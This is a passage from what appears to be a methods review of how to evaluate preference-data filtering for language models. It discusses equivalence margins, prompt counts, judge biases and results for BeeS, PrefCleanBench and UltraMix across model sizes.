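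Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because the margin can decide the outcome. *Equifinality* compared ten pairs of model designs. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from the data after the experiment, but uses them only to state which effect sizes the experiment rules out. When such a margin is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

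For preference training, a sensible margin depends on how much the full dataset helps. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, full-data training raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen 2.5 14B by 13 points, so a 3-point margin would allow a loss of at most about a quarter of that gain. Mistral 7B gained only 0.9 points, so a large enough test with the same margin would find that Mistral with no preference training is equivalent to the fully trained model. Setting the margin at a quarter of the full-data gain avoids this, but the test would have to be impractically large when that gain is very small.

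*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two checks that would be useful here. It compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, and it includes cases with a known difference. In preference learning, the first check could compare two training runs that differ only in seed, and the second could use a dataset with 45% of its labels reversed. A test that can't distinguish this dataset from a clean one of the same size is not sensitive enough to support a claim of equivalence.

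### How many prompts a test needs

If a judge compares two models directly and each prompt counts as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% on $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). The last column of the table gives the smallest margin at which two equally good models would have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

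| Test prompts | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest workable margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points | ±10.3 points |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | ±5.2 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | ±2.9 |
| 5,350 | 0.7 | ±1.3 | ±2.0 |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and PrefCleanBench used 200 for its win-or-tie rates. With 805 prompts, the 90% interval is ±2.9 points, so even a win rate of 50.2% would fail an equivalence test with a 3-point margin around 50%, because its interval extends to 53.1%. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

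For an 80% chance of success when two models are truly equal, the margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.645 for the 90% interval and 1.282 to allow for the estimated difference being too high or too low by chance. Singh also aims for an 80% chance but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which allows for error in only one direction and gives a success rate of about 60%. Singh's published sample sizes should therefore be about 39% larger.

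AlpacaEval usually compares two models by scoring each against a third. Both answer the same prompts, so a prompt affects the difference between their scores only if one model beats the third and the other loses to it. If that happens on 20% of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between two models near 50% is about ±3.1 points, compared with about ±4.9 if the scores were independent. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever possible. It requires the result for every prompt, which is one reason to publish those results.

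Results for individual prompts can also show differences that don't appear in the averages. In one of Singh's comparisons on GSM8K, the two compressed models scored within 0.6 points of each other. Yet on 9.1% of the questions, the first model was right and the second was wrong, and on 8.5% the reverse was true. Two preference-trained models can likewise have the same win rate but do well on different prompts.

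The formulas assume independent prompts. When questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage, the true standard error is larger than the formulas give. Miller found it to be three times as large on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The standard error for Anthropic-HH pairs also needs correcting if several come from one conversation. Sampling several answers per question reduces the variance. In Miller's example, two answers instead of one cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired tests and intervals from a table of individual results.

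Adding test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, three random seed sets gave win rates from 13.8% to 16.4%, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much variation and three runs per method, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about ±3.4 points.

### What happened to BeeS and PrefCleanBench on other models

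Deng and colleagues also tested BeeS, which keeps the pairs with large reward margins, on three instruction-tuned models from other families. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Training pairs | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% (14.7%) | 31.3% (31.6%) | 37.0% (32.6%) |
| Full dataset | 18.0% (18.8%) | 39.7% (38.2%) | 50.0% (46.8%) |
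| 6,000 chosen by BeeS | 26.0% (20.5%) | 46.2% (43.8%) | 50.2% (49.7%) |

The length-controlled lead over the full dataset was 8.0 points for Mistral, 6.5 for Qwen 7B and 0.2 for Qwen 14B. Filtering may help the larger Qwen model less because poor pairs do it less harm. But each lead is uncertain by several points, and the lead in raw win rate fell less between Qwen 7B and 14B, from 5.5 to 2.9 points. Deng and colleagues did not repeat the runs because they considered such experiments costly and "relatively robust".

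Qwen 14B reached almost the same length-controlled win rate with a tenth of the pairs as with the full dataset, the closest of the three results to equivalence. But with 805 prompts and one run per dataset, the subset could easily be 3 points better or worse than the full dataset. The comparison also doesn't include a random subset of 6,000 pairs. This omission matters most for Mistral, because the full dataset hardly helped and a random subset might have beaten it too.

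Yeh and Li tested their best cleaning method, which removes data by majority vote of six reward models, on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much cleaning changed the average reward and, in brackets, how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied against the one trained on uncleaned data.

| Model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
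| Llama 3 8B | +1.29 (70.5%) | +0.14 (65.0%) | +2.16 (77.0%) | +0.33 (75.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.09 (60.5%) | +0.11 (75.0%) | +2.65 (74.5%) | −0.16 (69.5%) |
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 (74.0%) | −0.05 (63.5%) | +1.43 (76.0%) | 0.00 (60.0%) |
| phi-2 | +0.66 (59.0%) | −0.07 (65.0%) | +1.63 (71.5%) | −0.31 (58.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.42 (65.5%) | +0.05 (62.5%) | +2.71 (73.5%) | −0.12 (59.0%) |

On Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, cleaning raised the average reward of all five models, which is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one model. On HelpSteer2, the smallest dataset, only Llama 3 8B clearly improved. So a developer with a few thousand pairs has less reason to expect a benefit than the Llama results alone suggest.

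The two measures disagree in five of the 20 cases. Mistral trained on cleaned UltraFeedback data won or tied 63.5% of comparisons, yet its average reward fell slightly. Ties can explain this. If two equally good models tied on 27% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 63.5%. Counting each tie as half a win would avoid the problem.

Selecting prompts by number of tags looked promising with Llama 3 8B but carried over less well, raising the average reward in 10 of the 20 cases. On Anthropic-HH, phi-2's reward fell from 5.63 to 4.38, and the model won or tied only 39.5% of comparisons.

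Majority removal generalized better to other losses than to other models. With Llama 3 8B and eight preference-learning algorithms, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. One exception was CPO on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell from 6.9 to 4.3 although the win-or-tie rate was 70.5%. Ties alone probably can't explain a gap that large, so GPT-4o and the reward model seem to have scored responses by different criteria.

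### UltraMix on eight models

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public DPO datasets on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then combined the best parts into a new dataset, UltraMix. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and a reward model scored both responses. In four of the datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs.

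The first version of UltraMix kept pairs with a good prompt and a chosen response that scored fairly high and above the rejected one. It had 170,000 pairs but did worse than the best existing dataset, TuluDPO, on several coding, mathematics and instruction-following tests. Djuhera and colleagues then added more pairs in those three areas. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and other skills.

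| Model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | UltraMix, 170,000 | UltraMix, 190,000 | Final lead over TuluDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 2.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 1.2 |
| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 1.3 |
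| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 38.7 | 1.1 |

The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by an average of 2.1 points for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1.2 points for the smaller ones. The benefit of curation therefore doesn't always shrink as models grow, although it seemed to with BeeS. Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so their scores don't depend on a judge's taste.

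Most of the final version's lead over TuluDPO came from the pairs that Djuhera and colleagues added after seeing the first version's weaknesses. The first version led TuluDPO by only about 0.2 points on average and did worse on two of the models. They tested the final version on the same 14 benchmarks that had guided the additions, so part of its lead may not carry over to other tests. New benchmarks, set aside until the dataset was final, would have shown whether it does.

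A simpler result in the paper is more informative about noisy labels. Djuhera and colleagues removed only the pairs in which the reward model preferred the rejected response, separately for each of the five datasets, and trained two models on each filtered dataset. The average score rose in all 10 cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on TuluDPO, it rose by 1.0 point, almost half of UltraMix's lead. They did not test removing the same number of pairs at random, but with one epoch of training per dataset, training length differed much less than in the tests of BeeS.

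UltraMix shows that a curated dataset can beat a somewhat larger one. It doesn't test whether a few thousand pairs would be enough, and the curation used every original label and a separately trained reward model.

### Faults in the judge

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists position bias and sensitivity to prompt wording among the systematic errors of AI judges. Position bias is a preference for a response because of where it appears, such as first. Yeh and Li addressed it by having GPT-4o score each pair in both orders and averaging the scores.

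A bias toward length is harder to remove. Yeh and Li instructed GPT-4o to consider "level of detail", which favours longer answers, although a cap of 256 tokens per response limited the effect. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds on its own responses, the average response grew 83% longer from the first round to the last. With BeeS, the final responses were 6% shorter than with standard training and won more often, so length doesn't explain BeeS's advantage there. Readers can make this check when a paper reports response lengths beside raw and length-controlled win rates.

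A filter and an evaluator can also share preferences. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o served as both a filter and the judge of the win-or-tie rate, with the same instructions in both roles. This overlap doesn't seem to have helped the filter much, since removal by GPT-4o scored below 50% on two of the four datasets. The majority committee had a less obvious overlap, because one of its six reward models comes from the same family, QRM, as one of the two extra reward models that Yeh and Li used to check their results. The main evaluator was not on the committee, but reward models with different names may still have been trained on the same public data.

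Using several judges helps less than one might expect because their errors can be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine can be worth only about two independent judges. A correlation of 0.44 between the judges' errors would be enough to cause this. Judges from different developers are better than more judges from one, and some human judgments are better still. Yeh and Li had people judge 50 comparisons. They report high agreement between these judgments and GPT-4o's, but don't give the figure.

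The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty that the usual standard error leaves out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimates that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, safety and political ideology. Testing on more prompts makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around an answer that still depends on the judge. Some of this variation should cancel when the same judge compares two similar models, so standard errors in preference learning may need less correction.

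Even random judge errors are a problem for claims of equivalence because they make models look more alike. Suppose the baseline truly wins 55% of comparisons and the judge picks the wrong response 20% of the time. The measured win rate is then 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%. The baseline's win rate is truly 5 points above 50% but measures only 3 points above, so an equivalence margin of 3 points on the judge's scale would allow a true difference of 5.

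Researchers can correct for this with a small calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to combine such a set with a larger one that only the judge has labelled. In the example, dividing the measured lead by 0.6 would recover the 5 points but also widen the interval by two-thirds. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate on one system's outputs may not apply to another's. The calibration set should therefore include responses from both models, especially if one has learned to write longer answers.

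### Gains in one skill and losses in another

A higher win rate in chat doesn't guarantee better reasoning or truthfulness, and training on a narrow dataset can cause large trade-offs. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks. The model's score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score fell from 55.0 to 45.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 76.4 to 69.9 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The average over all 14 benchmarks hardly changed, from 50.1 to 50.2.

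General datasets caused smaller shifts. TuluDPO raised the same model's score by 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and lowered its scores on two other tests by about 1 point each. Differences of 1 or 2 points on a single benchmark can easily be due to chance. UltraMix's 1.8-point lead over TuluDPO on HumanEval, for example, amounts to about three of the benchmark's 164 problems.

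The main tests of BeeS and UltraMix cover different skills. BeeS's evidence comes mostly from chat and summarisation, with no separate tests of mathematics, coding or factual accuracy. UltraMix's 14 benchmarks include no chat win rate and no test of safety. A fuller evaluation would set a margin for each skill and require the small dataset to stay within every margin. This is stricter than comparing averages and needs more prompts for each skill, but it would detect a filter that improves answers to ordinary questions by dropping most of the pairs that teach a model to refuse dangerous ones.

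### From 14 billion parameters to much larger models

Deng and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and left models of 70 billion or more to future work. The largest models tested by Yeh and Li, and by Djuhera and colleagues, have 8 billion. The trends within these ranges differ. BeeS helped less at 14 billion than at 7 billion, while UltraMix helped more at 7 or 8 billion than at 3 billion or below. Im and Li's results on noise tolerance don't separate the effects of model size and training.

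The exchange rate for random flips describes the labels, so it doesn't depend on model size. How efficiently a model uses those labels does, and the best filter threshold, learning rate and β may too. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If that share kept rising at the same rate with the logarithm of model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would do best with about 99% of the pairs. Results from two models are weak evidence for this forecast, but they are a reason not to reuse a small model's threshold for a larger one.

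Testing three model sizes allows only a rough extrapolation. Suppose researchers measure a method's lead at 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, and fit a straight line to the results against the logarithm of size. The predicted lead at 64 billion has a standard error of 2.3 points, so its 95% interval is about ±4.5 points even if the trend is straight. A few runs at the larger size, with the prediction written down beforehand, would be more informative than many runs at the smaller ones.

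The benchmarks may also have to change. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of GSM8K questions correctly after training on UltraMix. A much larger model would get nearly all of them right with either dataset, so the test would be too easy to show a difference between the datasets.
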